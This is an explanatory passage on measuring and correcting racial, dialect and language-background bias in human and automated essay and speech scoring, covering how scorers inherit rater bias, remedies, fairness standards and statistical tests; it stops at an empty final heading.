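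Adding groups to the experiment can help separate these explanations. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji's study of housing decisions. They gave ten models the same sentences in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both Nigerian varieties are associated with Black speakers but differ in prestige, so comparing them shows how models respond to that difference. A grading experiment could do the same with names by including White names that suggest poverty.

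A more serious limit is that large testing programmes usually hide the author's name. A trained scorer like the one in Texas scores the essay alone, so the label "Black" could not affect its score. Labels matter more for the prompted tools that teachers use, because Tan and colleagues note that education companies can access databases linking academic records with race.

Quinn signaled race through the brother's name in the story, which is closer to real testing. He argues that his findings may apply better to anonymous scoring of state exams, where essays contain such hints, than to teachers grading students they know. Trained scorers could also respond to a name in an essay.

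But removing names doesn't remove every cue. In *Bias in the Writing of Prose and Its Appraisal*, McArthur (1981) had four teachers, two of them from a Hispanic background, blindly rate 100 paragraphs by fifth and sixth graders. On several parts of the scoring scheme, the difference between the ratings of Hispanic-surnamed and other students depended on the rater's background. With only two raters from each background, this may reflect the individual raters more than their ethnicity. It still shows that raters can treat two groups' work differently without being told who wrote it.

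A scorer can therefore pass a test that uses only names and still be biased. On Törnberg's hireability question, the models slightly favoured Black people when tested with names alone, but strongly penalised African American English.

### Giving people and models the same materials

None of these experiments tested both human raters and a language model on the same randomised materials. Doing so would let researchers measure each rater's bias directly for the cue being tested, rather than only the difference between raters.

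Suppose raters score science answers for content alone, and each answer exists in standard English and African American English, with either a White-coded or a Black-coded name. Human raters see one version of each answer, chosen at random, and the model scores all four. The results might look like this:

| Change | Human raters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-coded name instead of White-coded name | −0.1 | 0 |
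| African American English instead of standard English | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The usual comparison with human scores would find no dialect bias in the model, because the model and the human raters penalize dialect equally. The experiment would show that both took 0.3 points off equally good science, as long as the rewriting had not made the answers less clear. It would also show that replacing the human raters with the model would remove the penalty for names but not the one for dialect.

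The answers should cover the whole range of quality, because a bias can disappear at the bottom of the scale. The human raters should be the people who normally score the test, with their usual training and rubric. Otherwise, a difference between the raters and the model might come from the choice of raters.

The registered experiment *Teacher Biases and AI* comes close to this design. Teachers mark one real student's script under randomly varied names, some with AI help and some without. The experiment tests whether AI help increases or reduces the effect of the name. This matters for schools where teachers have the final say, but the experiment would not measure the bias of a model scoring alone.

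## How bias in human labels passes into a trained scorer

Developers rarely give a trained scorer the author's name, face or race. The scorer can still reproduce a racial bias in its training labels, because the work contains clues to who produced it. How much of the bias it reproduces depends on how good those clues are and on what the raters were reacting to.

### The inheritance formula

Developers usually train a scorer to minimise squared error, the average of (predicted score − human score)². The scorer bases its predictions on features, which are whatever the program extracts from an essay, from a word count to the hundreds of numbers inside a language model. For essays with the same features, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average human score. If three such essays received a 2, a 3 and a 4, the best prediction for all three is 3.

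Suppose that human raters score group A correctly but take a fixed amount off every group B essay. Essays with the same features may come from either group, so their average human score includes only part of the deduction:

points lost = rater bias × probability that group B wrote an essay with these features

Averaging the points lost over each group's essays and subtracting gives the gap that the scorer inherits:

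inherited gap = rater bias × (average probability of B among B's essays − average probability of B among A's essays)

If the raters take off 0.4 points and the two averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the scorer inherits 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16 points. Here is one way those averages could arise, with equal numbers of essays from each group:

| Kind of essay | Share of A's essays | Share of B's essays | Probability of B | Points lost |
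|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisably from group A | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Could be from either group | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Recognisably from group B | 0% | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

Group B loses 0.28 points on average and group A loses 0.12. The scorer has spread the raters' deduction to some group A students, whom the raters never penalised. A group A student whose essay could have come from either group loses 0.2. Group B students with recognisable essays still lose the full 0.4.

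If the features identified every writer's group, the scorer would inherit the full 0.4-point gap, like the earlier model that copied its raters. If the features gave no information about group, every essay would have a probability of 0.5. The scorer would then take 0.2 points off every essay, which could matter at a pass mark, but it would inherit none of the gap. Between these extremes, the difference in brackets equals the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain, provided the probabilities are accurate. A more detailed model can therefore inherit more bias than a simpler one, because its features may reveal more about each writer's group.

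The formula assumes a flat deduction based on group alone. If raters instead penalize something in the text, a scorer can learn the penalty directly, without identifying anyone's group. Suppose raters take 0.5 points off for a grammatical form that appears in 30 percent of group B's essays and 2 percent of group A's. This adds 0.14 points to the gap between the groups. A scorer that detects the form can reproduce the full 0.14 points, even though the form explains only about 15 percent of the variation in group membership.

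### Bias that the model adds

A model can also treat groups differently in ways that its raters did not. This can happen when a group wrote few of the training essays. The model then learns what good writing looks like mainly from other groups' essays, and may misjudge writing that is good in different ways.

A trained scorer can also favour one group over another because it relies on proxies such as length. In the PERSUADE collection, White students averaged 427 words, Black students 393 and Asian students 504 (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*). Human raters gave Asian students slightly lower scores than White students, 3.37 against 3.42. A program that gave 0.2 points too much for every extra 100 words would raise Asian students' scores by 0.15 points relative to White students' and lower Black students' by 0.07. This may help explain why several trained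 scorers have favoured Asian students.

A third possible cause is pretraining, the general training a language model gets before it is trained on labelled essays. Pretraining can leave the model with biases, such as the one against African American English that Törnberg found, and training on a few thousand labelled essays may not remove them.

Comparing methods trained on the same labels can show how much of the bias depends on the model. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) tested nine older methods on 20,626 PERSUADE essays covering 12 topics. Its main results concern economic status, not race. Economic status explained some of the variation in both the size and the direction of one neural network's scoring errors on 10 topics, but it explained neither for a BERT-based scorer on any topic. The race analysis grouped all non-White students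 together, which could hide opposite errors, such as scores that are too high for Asian students and too low for Black students.

### How much essays reveal about race

The inheritance formula depends on how well a scorer's features predict the writer's group, which researchers can measure. Kwako and Ormerod of Cambium Assessment trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to score PERSUADE essays. They froze the features it used for scoring and trained a simple classifier to predict each student's race from those features.

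The predictions of students' race were poor. Kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, never exceeded 0.21 for identifying Black students or 0.34 for White students on any of the 15 essay topics. A yes-or-no guess with a kappa of 0.2 explains roughly 4 percent of the variation in group membership. At that level, less than 0.02 points of a flat 0.4-point deduction would pass into a scorer. This is a rough lower estimate, because a model's internal probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no guesses.

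Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, got similar results at ETS. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to sort PERSUADE essays into five racial categories. It was right 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always guessing White. They also prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4o to infer race from sets of five essays by students of the same race. GPT-4 most often answered Asian and GPT-4o most often answered White, whichever group had written the essays.

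These models are old or small, and a current model might detect clues to race that they missed. Even when models predict race poorly, a scorer may still penalize features of the text itself, such as the grammatical form in the earlier example.

First language can be easier to detect, but a model's accuracy should be compared with that of always giving the most common answer. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics and asked whether each writer was a native English speaker, but did not test race. GPT-4o almost always gave an answer and was right 82 percent of the time on average, while always answering "native" would have been right about 92 percent of the time.

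GPT-4o beat the baseline of always answering "native" only on essays about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers. It was right 86 percent of the time on those essays, compared with 75 percent for the baseline. Kwako and Ormerod's classifier also did much better on this topic than on the others, identifying English learners with a kappa of 0.75.

### How much bias gets through

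Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether XLNet scored racial groups differently from the human raters. On 10,356 test essays, XLNet agreed with the human scores more closely than two human raters agreed with each other, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.864. Among students with the same human score, it scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students. They concluded that the model slightly magnified a gap already present in the human scores.

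Random error in the human scores could produce a difference of the same size. White students' human scores averaged 0.30 points higher than Black students', and about a quarter of such a gap can show up as false bias with PERSUADE's public scores. That is about 0.07 standard deviations, if one standard deviation is about a point. So the result is weak evidence that XLNet added any bias. It also does not show how much bias the model inherited from the raters, because the model was judged against their scores. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that the model could even be fairer than the raters.

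Speech allows a more revealing test because human raters hear accents, while a scorer can be limited to transcripts. In *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, Kwako (2023) studied 15,000 English learners in American schools. The study compared students by gender and first language, not race, and the language comparison set Spanish speakers against speakers of nine other languages or language families. Kwako trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict human speaking scores from automatic transcripts.

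Kwako compared students with equal proficiency in listening, reading and writing. This improved on his earlier work with Wan, which included speaking scores in the measure of proficiency. In grades 9 to 12, the speaking scores that human raters gave the other language groups differed from Spanish speakers' by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, mostly in the other groups' favour. BERT increased that difference by 0.025, a statistically significant but very small amount. In grades 2 and 3, it did not significantly increase the difference.

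If the raters had simply penalised Spanish accents, BERT could have learned the penalty only by recognising Spanish speakers from their words. It seems to have been bad at this, because when Kwako trained BERT to identify students' first languages, it labelled nearly everyone a Spanish speaker. By the inheritance formula, BERT should then have shown a much smaller gap than the raters did. Its gap was slightly larger, so the cause probably lies in what the students said, and Kwako reaches a similar conclusion. Spanish speakers may have given weaker answers, or the raters may have marked down wording that was more common among them. The anchor can't be used to tell which, because students with equal skill in reading and writing may not be equally skilled in speaking.

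Video gives raters still more to react to. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,887 answers from mock interviews for an entry-level office job, each rated by five people. Two other people recorded each interviewee's race, gender, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any facial marks, along with how much of the room was visible and what was on the wall.

A program given only these characteristics could predict whether an answer had received an above-average rating. Its F1 score, which reflects both how many above-average answers it found and how well it avoided false alarms, was 0.742. Calling every answer above average scored 0.675, and a neural network that analysed the video and sound scored 0.727. In a model that combined the network's predictions with the characteristics, the characteristics had a total importance of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for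 the network's predictions.

These figures may overstate how much the ratings depended on interviewees' characteristics, because each interviewee had answered eight questions and the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. With nine characteristics recorded for about 250 people, the program could have recognised individuals and predicted their ratings from their other answers. A simpler method, which added up a separate effect for each characteristic, scored 0.572, not far above the 0.531 for random guessing. Leong and colleagues make no causal claim and note that some characteristics could stand in for relevant skills. They also found almost no agreement between the network's predictions and the recorded characteristics, which suggests that the network inherited little of any bias based on those characteristics.

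A prompted model has no local labels to inherit bias from, but it could infer a writer's background and score the essay accordingly. Yang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o score the same essays in separate sessions, with three scored examples in the prompt. When GPT-4o had correctly identified students' language background, that background explained an extra 9.3 percent of the variation in scoring error after controlling for the human score. When it had not, the effect was not significant. Their regression also found an additional error of 0.502 points when GPT-4o had correctly identified a non-native speaker.

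This doesn't establish that GPT-4o used the students' background. The non-native speakers it could identify probably wrote the essays with the most language errors. If GPT-4o scores weak essays differently from human raters, the same pattern would appear without any inference about the writer. An experiment that changed only the stated language background would be a better test. It is also unclear from the study whether a positive error means that GPT-4o scored above or below the raters.

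### Correcting or removing ratings

Some remedies try to remove rater bias from the labels. In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023) added terms to a BERT scorer for each human rater's bias towards each possible score and for the rater's consistency. They used 118,079 answers scored by 203 teachers. The terms seemed worth adding because teachers agreed very little, with a kappa of only 0.083 in the 523 cases where more than one teacher had scored an answer.

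Adding rater terms raised kappa between predicted and actual scores from 0.617 to 0.628, and letting each teacher's bias also depend on the content of the question and answer raised it to 0.641. Rater terms can correct for severity. If a strict teacher marks mostly Black students, an ordinary scorer may learn to give low scores to features of those students' answers, while a scorer with rater terms can attribute the low scores to the teacher.

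But kappa rose because the model predicted each teacher's own scores better, and those scores reflect any prejudice the teacher has. For a teacher who marks down African American English, the most accurate model would also predict lower scores for it. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce bias. A developer could instead score everyone as an average teacher would, which removes individual quirks but keeps any bias that most teachers share.

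Developers can also remove suspect raters or ratings. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) recruited raters from several racial groups to judge 810 job candidates' social skills. They dropped raters whose scores correlated weakly with the others' or differed from them by more than a point on average, leaving 31. Their models' average error then differed between racial groups by at most 18 percent of a standard deviation. This error was measured against the remaining raters' scores, so it can't reveal a bias those raters shared.

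Removing the rater who disagrees with the others can increase bias. If six of seven raters take 0.4 points off group B's work and the seventh is fair, the average bias across all seven is 0.34 points. Dropping the seventh raises it to 0.4. Recruiting raters from different backgrounds makes a shared prejudice less likely, but people of different races can hold the same prejudice about a dialect.

In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) looked for signs of bias in the comments raters wrote to justify their scores, and proposed leaving essays with potentially biased scores out of the training data. If every rater gave the same improper reason for a score, agreement statistics would miss the bias, but the comments could expose it. This method can't detect prejudice that raters don't put into words.

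### Rebalancing and generating essays

Adding more work from a small group helps when data is scarce, but it doesn't correct the labels. In the example with the 0.16-point inherited gap, a developer might count every group B essay twice. Group B would then account for two thirds of the essays that could be from either group, so the scorer would take 0.27 points off each of them instead of 0.2. Both groups would lose more points, and the inherited gap would still be 0.16.

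Rebalancing can also shrink a gap by making a scorer less accurate. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT to score answers from California's eighth-grade science test. They compared English learners with other students, not racial groups. For questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, the results depended heavily on whose answers they used for training:

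| Scores from | Median gap between groups | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.49 | |
| BERT, natural mix of students | 0.47 | 76% |
| BERT, equal numbers from each group | 0.37 | 76% |
| BERT, English learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

The model trained only on English learners had the smallest gap, but it got nearly half the scores wrong. The balanced model had a smaller gap with no loss of accuracy, which could mean less bias or just a different set of errors. When Guo and colleagues had at least 1,000 answers from English learners, none of the training mixes produced a gap significantly different from the gap in human scores.

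A newer option is to have a language model write the missing essays. Badola and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of essays that had the same score and were written by students of the same race. They asked each model to guess the students' race and then write new essays that deserved that score. They added the generated essays for every group except White students to a DeBERTa scorer's training data, then tested the scorer on 2,000 real essays. The table gives each group's standardized mean difference (SMD) from the human scores.

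| Essays added | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, race guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, race guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, race guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, race guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

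Adding the generated essays moved every SMD closer to zero, and Badola and colleagues conclude that the essays helped to reduce bias. However, the original scorer had been too generous to all groups by about the same amount, and the added essays corrected this leniency. The differences between groups were no smaller afterwards, and with GPT-4o they were slightly larger, though the test set was too small for this to be strong evidence.

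Generated essays can also carry the raters' bias. If raters mark Black students' essays too low, the ones scored 3 are better than other students' essays scored 3. A language model that imitates those essays will write essays that are too good for their label, and a scorer trained on its output will learn the same bias.

### Removing information about the group

A scorer can learn a flat deduction only through group cues, so an obvious remedy is to remove them. Kwako tried this with adversarial training, in which BERT learned to score answers while unlearning anything that helped it predict gender or first language. The differences between groups did not change significantly. BERT could barely predict either characteristic before this training, so there was little to remove.

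Where cues to race are stronger, removing them can also remove information about quality. Quality is a cue to race whenever one group has had worse schooling and writes weaker essays. If a scorer's features held no information about race, its scores would satisfy independence, the criterion that Johnson and McCaffrey reject, and any real difference between the groups' essays would disappear from the scores along with the bias. A developer would have to remove only the cues that are unrelated to quality, and biased human scores are a poor guide to which those are.

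Kwako also tried mixing BERT's speaking scores with the scores he would expect from each student's listening, reading and writing. The more weight he gave to the expected scores, the smaller the group differences became. When he used only the expected scores, the differences vanished, but the "speaking" score no longer depended on anything the student had said. This method is only as fair as the expected scores, and it discards real differences between speaking and the other skills.

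### Why a closer match can preserve bias

Developers usually judge a remedy by whether it moves machine scores closer to human scores. When the raters are biased, a remedy can pass that test by restoring their bias.

In the earlier example, the scorer inherited 0.16 points of a 0.4-point bias. Suppose that the groups write equally well and scores have a standard deviation of 1. The raters lower group B's average by 0.4 and the scorer lowers it by 0.28, so group B's SMD is 0.12. The raters don't lower group A's average, but the scorer lowers it by 0.12, so group A's SMD is −0.12. Both SMDs exceed the customary limit of 0.10 in absolute value. A developer who adjusted the scorer until both were zero would raise its bias from 0.16 to the full 0.4. Richer features could also raise the bias. If they increased the difference in average probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, the scorer would agree better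 with its raters and inherit 0.24 points.

To remove a bias that raters share, developers have to change the labels using evidence other than the labels themselves. If raters were reacting to names or faces, new raters could score the work without seeing either. If an experiment showed that raters take 0.4 points off group B's essays, developers could add 0.4 points to those labels before training. The trained scorer would not need anyone's race as an input.

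The correction would be only as accurate as the estimate of the raters' bias. If their real bias were 0.2, the corrected labels would favour group B by 0.2. By the same formula, the scorer would then favour group B by 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08 points.

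## From estimates of bias to a judgment of fairness

Suppose researchers have used a defensible anchor to separate the biases. They estimate that the true gap between groups A and B is zero, that the human raters have a bias of −0.3, meaning they score group B 0.3 points too low, and that the model has a bias of −0.1. Whether the model is fair still depends on what an evaluator requires, and evaluators' requirements differ.

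### Four standards

The most common standard is that the machine should add no bias to human scoring. Nesbitt and Quesen, writing for the research organisation WestEd, apply this standard by asking evaluators to check that every student group gets scores of the same quality from the machine as from human raters. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), evaluators typically report only each group's standardized mean difference (SMD), although several other checks exist.

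A more demanding standard is that the machine should be unbiased between groups with equal true scores even if its raters are biased, so a machine that reproduces their prejudice fails. Johnson and McCaffrey built their tests around this standard. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* likewise calls a model biased if it predicts different scores for groups with the same true level of whatever it measures.

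Some evaluators ask instead whether the machine is less biased than the raters it would replace. A school may have to choose between them even though both are flawed. Yu, Xi and Shetty, in *Differential Parity*, propose comparing two sets of decisions with each other, because people disagree about what absolute fairness means and its definitions often conflict. The comparison shows which set treats group B more favourably, but not which is less biased.

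The last standard is that the machine should not widen gaps in outcomes, such as who passes, gets hired or wins a place. This standard has the most support in hiring. American federal guidelines from 1978 contain a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection procedure has adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026) describes a landmark 1984 case in which the Golden Rule Insurance Company claimed that a licensing test for insurance agents was unfair because it lowered minority candidates' pass rates. The article also gives the usual objection to comparing pass rates alone, that an employer could equalise them by choosing people at random.

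The table shows how the example and two other models fare under all four standards, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that any bias affects only group B.

| | Example | Model that copies its raters | Unbiased model, raters too generous to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Human bias | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model bias | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| SMD for group B | 0.2 (flagged) | 0 (passes) | −0.2 (flagged) |
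| Adds no bias? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbiased at equal true scores? | No | No | Yes |
| Less biased than the raters? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gap no wider than before? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the example, the model's SMD is twice the customary limit of 0.10, so the model would fail a strict test of agreement with human scores. But it adds no bias, and its scores differ from the raters' only because it has removed two thirds of their bias. A testing programme could defend replacing its raters with this model, but the scores would still be biased because a third of the raters' bias remains.

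The last column is the hardest case. The raters had been giving group B 0.2 points too much, so switching to an accurate model widens the gap from −0.3 to −0.5. Someone who cares most about outcomes could oppose the switch because group B students would lose places they now get. Someone who cares most about accuracy would answer that the gap is in the essays themselves, and schools should deal with it there. Better estimates of bias would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept every number in the column.

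### From a biased score to a biased decision

How much a bias changes outcomes depends on where the pass mark lies. Suppose group A's scores follow a bell curve, and group B's follow the same curve shifted down because the raters or the model take a fixed amount off every group B essay.

| Pass mark | Group A passing | Group B passing, human raters | Group B passing, model | B's rate ÷ A's, human raters | B's rate ÷ A's, model |
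|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's average | 50.0% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 SD above it | 15.9% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 2 SD above it | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The human raters' scores would break the four-fifths rule at all three pass marks, and the model's scores would break it only at the highest. Even so, if 100,000 group B students took the test and the pass mark were at group B's average, the model's bias of only a tenth of a point would cause about 4,000 of them to fail. At the highest pass mark, the number falls to about 490, but that is more than a fifth of the group B students who would have passed without the bias.

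An essay is often only one part of a test, in which case bias in its score usually has a smaller effect on the final result. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also comparing section and total scores calculated from machine ratings with those calculated from human ratings.

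Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, offer a way to test the decisions themselves. They carry the logic of item bias over from test questions to decisions. A decision rule shows differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if people from two groups who are equal on a "fair attribute" have different chances of getting the decision:

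P(decision | fair attribute, group A) ≠ P(decision | fair attribute, group B)

The fair attribute is whatever ought to determine the decision. On an essay test with a pass mark, it would be the true score.

Suppose the model in the example also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. A group A student whose true score is 0.05 points above the pass mark has a 57 percent chance of passing, while a group B student with the same true score has a 43 percent chance. At half a point above the mark, the chances are 95 and 91 percent. At a full point above it, almost everyone in both groups passes. The same deduction from every group B essay therefore reduces the chance of passing most for students near the pass mark.

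Suk and Han call DAF uniform if the ratio between the two groups' odds is the same at every level of the fair attribute, and nonuniform if it changes. The example is close to uniform, because group A's odds of passing are 1.7 times group B's just above the mark and 2.0 times at half a point above. A model that marked down African American English only in excellent essays would produce nonuniform DAF. Logistic regression can test for both:

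log-odds of the decision = α₀ + α₁ × attribute + α₂ × group + α₃ × attribute × group

The DAF is uniform if α₃ is zero and α₂ is not, and nonuniform if α₃ is not zero. Suk and Han adapt two other tests. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts people into bands by the fair attribute and compares the groups within each band, but it often misses nonuniform DAF. The residual-based test uses machine learning to predict decisions from the fair attribute alone, then checks whether the prediction errors differ between groups.

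Suk and Han tried the framework on a program that predicted which of 11,532 American children would have to repeat kindergarten. The fair attribute was a summary of six test scores in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. When the program recommended holding back every child with a predicted probability of at least 0.40, all three methods detected DAF by race. Lower cut-offs gave the same result. None of the methods detected DAF at cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.50, and Suk and Han concluded that a cut-off above 0.40 could make the program free of DAF.

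That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A higher cut-off holds back fewer children, which leaves less data for detecting a difference. At a cut-off of 0.45, the fitted curves still differed somewhat by race among the children with the lowest scores.

The method also depends on the fair attribute being fair. If an evaluator used human essay scores as the attribute, a model that copied its raters' bias would pass.

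### When "no significant difference" means little

Suppose the difference between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. For a group of 50 students with an average difference of −0.12, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.29 to 0.05. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data fit a difference of −0.29 about as well as one of 0.05. In a group of 5,000, a trivial difference of −0.02 would be significant. An evaluator who looked only at significance would flag the difference in the large group but not the one in the small group.

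An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no important difference. The evaluator first chooses a margin, such as 0.10 in either direction, and assumes that the real difference lies outside it until the data show otherwise. One part of the test checks whether the data rule out a difference of −0.10 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference of 0.10 or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5 percent level, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90 percent interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

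The group of 50 could not pass even if its average difference were zero, because the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14. A group with no real difference needs about 310 students to have an 80 percent chance of passing, and a group with a real difference of 0.05 needs about 890. Small groups will therefore often fail because there is too little data to tell whether the machine treats them differently.

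The margin should depend on how the scores will be used. In the earlier table, a bias of 0.10 caused four in every hundred group B students to fail when the pass mark was at group A's average. A programme that considers this too many needs a narrower margin, and it should choose one before seeing the results.

An equivalence test on the SMD can show only that the machine adds little bias to the raters' scores. To show that the machine itself has little bias, the evaluator must include the uncertainty in the anchor. Suppose an experiment estimates the raters' bias with a standard error of 0.05, and a comparison of scores estimates the difference between machine and raters with a standard error of 0.02. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the machine's bias is √(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.054. The 90 percent interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate,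 so the machine can pass with a margin of 0.10 only if its estimated bias is almost zero. Scoring more essays by machine would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the experiment.

Small groups cause similar trouble for pass rates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that researchers usually report fairness measures as single numbers, although these measures are noisy estimates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a standard large-sample test for common groups and a Bayesian test for rare ones. The Bayesian test combines the observed counts with a starting assumption about the rates, then simulates the range of gaps that could have produced those counts. For example, if 2 of 20 students pass and every pass rate was equally plausible beforehand, the 95 percent range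 for the group's real pass rate runs from 3 to 30 percent. These tests adapt to group size, but they are tests for a difference, so a non-significant result still does not establish that the groups are equal.

### Borrowing information from other groups

*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, published online in the Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics in December 2025, offers another way to handle small groups. Its method combines empirical Bayes estimation with loss functions. The article reports that this method outperforms traditional approaches, partly because it is robust to small samples.

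Both ideas have been used in research on item bias. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, combined each question's observed bias with a bell curve for how bias varied across questions. In *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* (2000), they also accounted for the losses from wrong decisions, and found that the resulting rule performed better than competing rules under reasonable assumptions about those losses.

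A simple version for automated scoring treats each group as one draw from a population of groups:

estimated difference = weight × group's observed difference + (1 − weight) × average over all groups

weight = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + sampling variance)

Suppose real differences average zero across groups and have a standard deviation of 0.08, or a variance of 0.0064. For the group of 50 students, the sampling variance is 0.6² ÷ 50, or 0.0072. The weight is 0.47, so an observed difference of −0.12 becomes an estimate of −0.06. For a group of 5,000, the weight is 0.99 and the estimate stays at −0.12.

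The evaluator must then decide whether to flag the group. In this example, there is a 23 percent probability that the small group's real difference exceeds 0.10 in either direction. If missing such a difference is no worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator should not flag the group. If missing one is five times as bad, the expected loss from not flagging is 5 × 0.23 = 1.15, compared with 0.77 for flagging, so the evaluator should flag it. A loss function makes the relative weight of the two errors explicit, while an ordinary significance test leaves it implicit in the choice of a 5 percent threshold.

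Borrowing information from other groups is less reliable when a group is unlike them. If a model inaccurately scores responses in a dialect that only one small group uses, the calculation will pull that group's large difference towards the average and may make it look harmless. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the original difference next to the adjusted one.

### What the testing profession asks for

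The main professional guide in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations issued in 2014. As *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* summarises it, a fair test measures the same thing for everyone, and nobody gains or loses because of a characteristic unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Of the four standards in the example, this definition is closest to the one that requires scoring to be unbiased at equal true scores. A bias is not acceptable just because human raters share it, and a gap in average scores does not by itself make a test unfair.

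Casabianca and colleagues turn these principles into a list of evidence for automated scorers. Evaluators should first check whether human raters agree as well on each group's answers as they do overall, and whether the ratings used for training are fair. They should then compare human and machine scores by group and run item-bias analyses. For prompted models, the list also includes evidence that scores stay consistent over time and a report on the model's pretraining data.

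Following this list would reveal much more than reporting only SMDs, but it could still miss a bias that all the programme's raters share.

The 2026 article also compares the profession's approach with that of machine-learning researchers, who mostly study decisions and often treat the correct answer as observable. Researchers can observe whether a student drops out of college, for example, but no one can directly observe how well an essay was written. The article recommends first establishing that the scores mean the same thing for every group, then using machine-learning methods to find and reduce unfairness in the decisions. The order matters because adjusting the decisions cannot fix scores that mean different things for different groups.

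Some adjustments also raise legal problems. In the example, a developer could make the model unbiased by adding 0.1 points to every group B score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal in the United States to modify employment test scores by race, and the article warns that many corrections of this kind could have legal consequences in educational testing too.

### Whether a rubric can be unjust

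All the estimates of bias in the example depend on taking the rubric as given, which many writing scholars do not do. Poe (2024), in *A Reflective Analysis*, argues that no test is free of culture and that the *Standards* leave the social consequences of assessment largely unexamined. Asao Inoue, one of the scholars Poe discusses, has argued elsewhere that grading everyone against a single standard of English favours students who grew up with it, even when the reader tries to be fair. He proposes grading students on the work they put in instead. On this view, a scorer with no bias at equal true scores may still be unfair, because the standard it applies accurately may be unjust.

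A historical example gives this argument some support. Dorans and Cook, in *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), recall that the US Army tested more than 1.7 million men around the end of the First World War. Literate English speakers took one test, and other recruits took another based on pictures and pantomime. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham put the scores on a combined scale, even though the two tests did not measure the same thing, and concluded that Black people, Jews and southern Europeans were innately less intelligent. More accurate scoring of either test would not have corrected that error.

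One reply is that rejecting many bad rubrics requires no new theory of justice, because the profession's own principles already rule them out. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college admissions test, took off a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. According to the 2026 article on fairness, this was unfair because the test was not supposed to measure willingness to take risks. It would have been unfair even if every racial group had been equally cautious. By the same reasoning, a science rubric that deducts points for African American English is faulty.

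That reply does not work for a test whose stated purpose is to measure standard written English. Defenders can say that universities and employers expect standard English, and that a student who passes without learning it may be at a disadvantage later. Critics can answer that the expectation itself is unjust and that tests help to keep it in place. Statistical models of rater bias can't settle this dispute, because it is about what schools should teach and reward.

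Evaluators can still show how much depends on the answer. The Texas essay rubric scores ideas and language conventions separately, so the state could report the racial gap in each score. If most of the gap came from conventions, the choice of rubric would matter more than any remaining bias in the scoring. Changing the conventions score would do little to close the gap if most of it came from ideas.

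### What an evaluator should report

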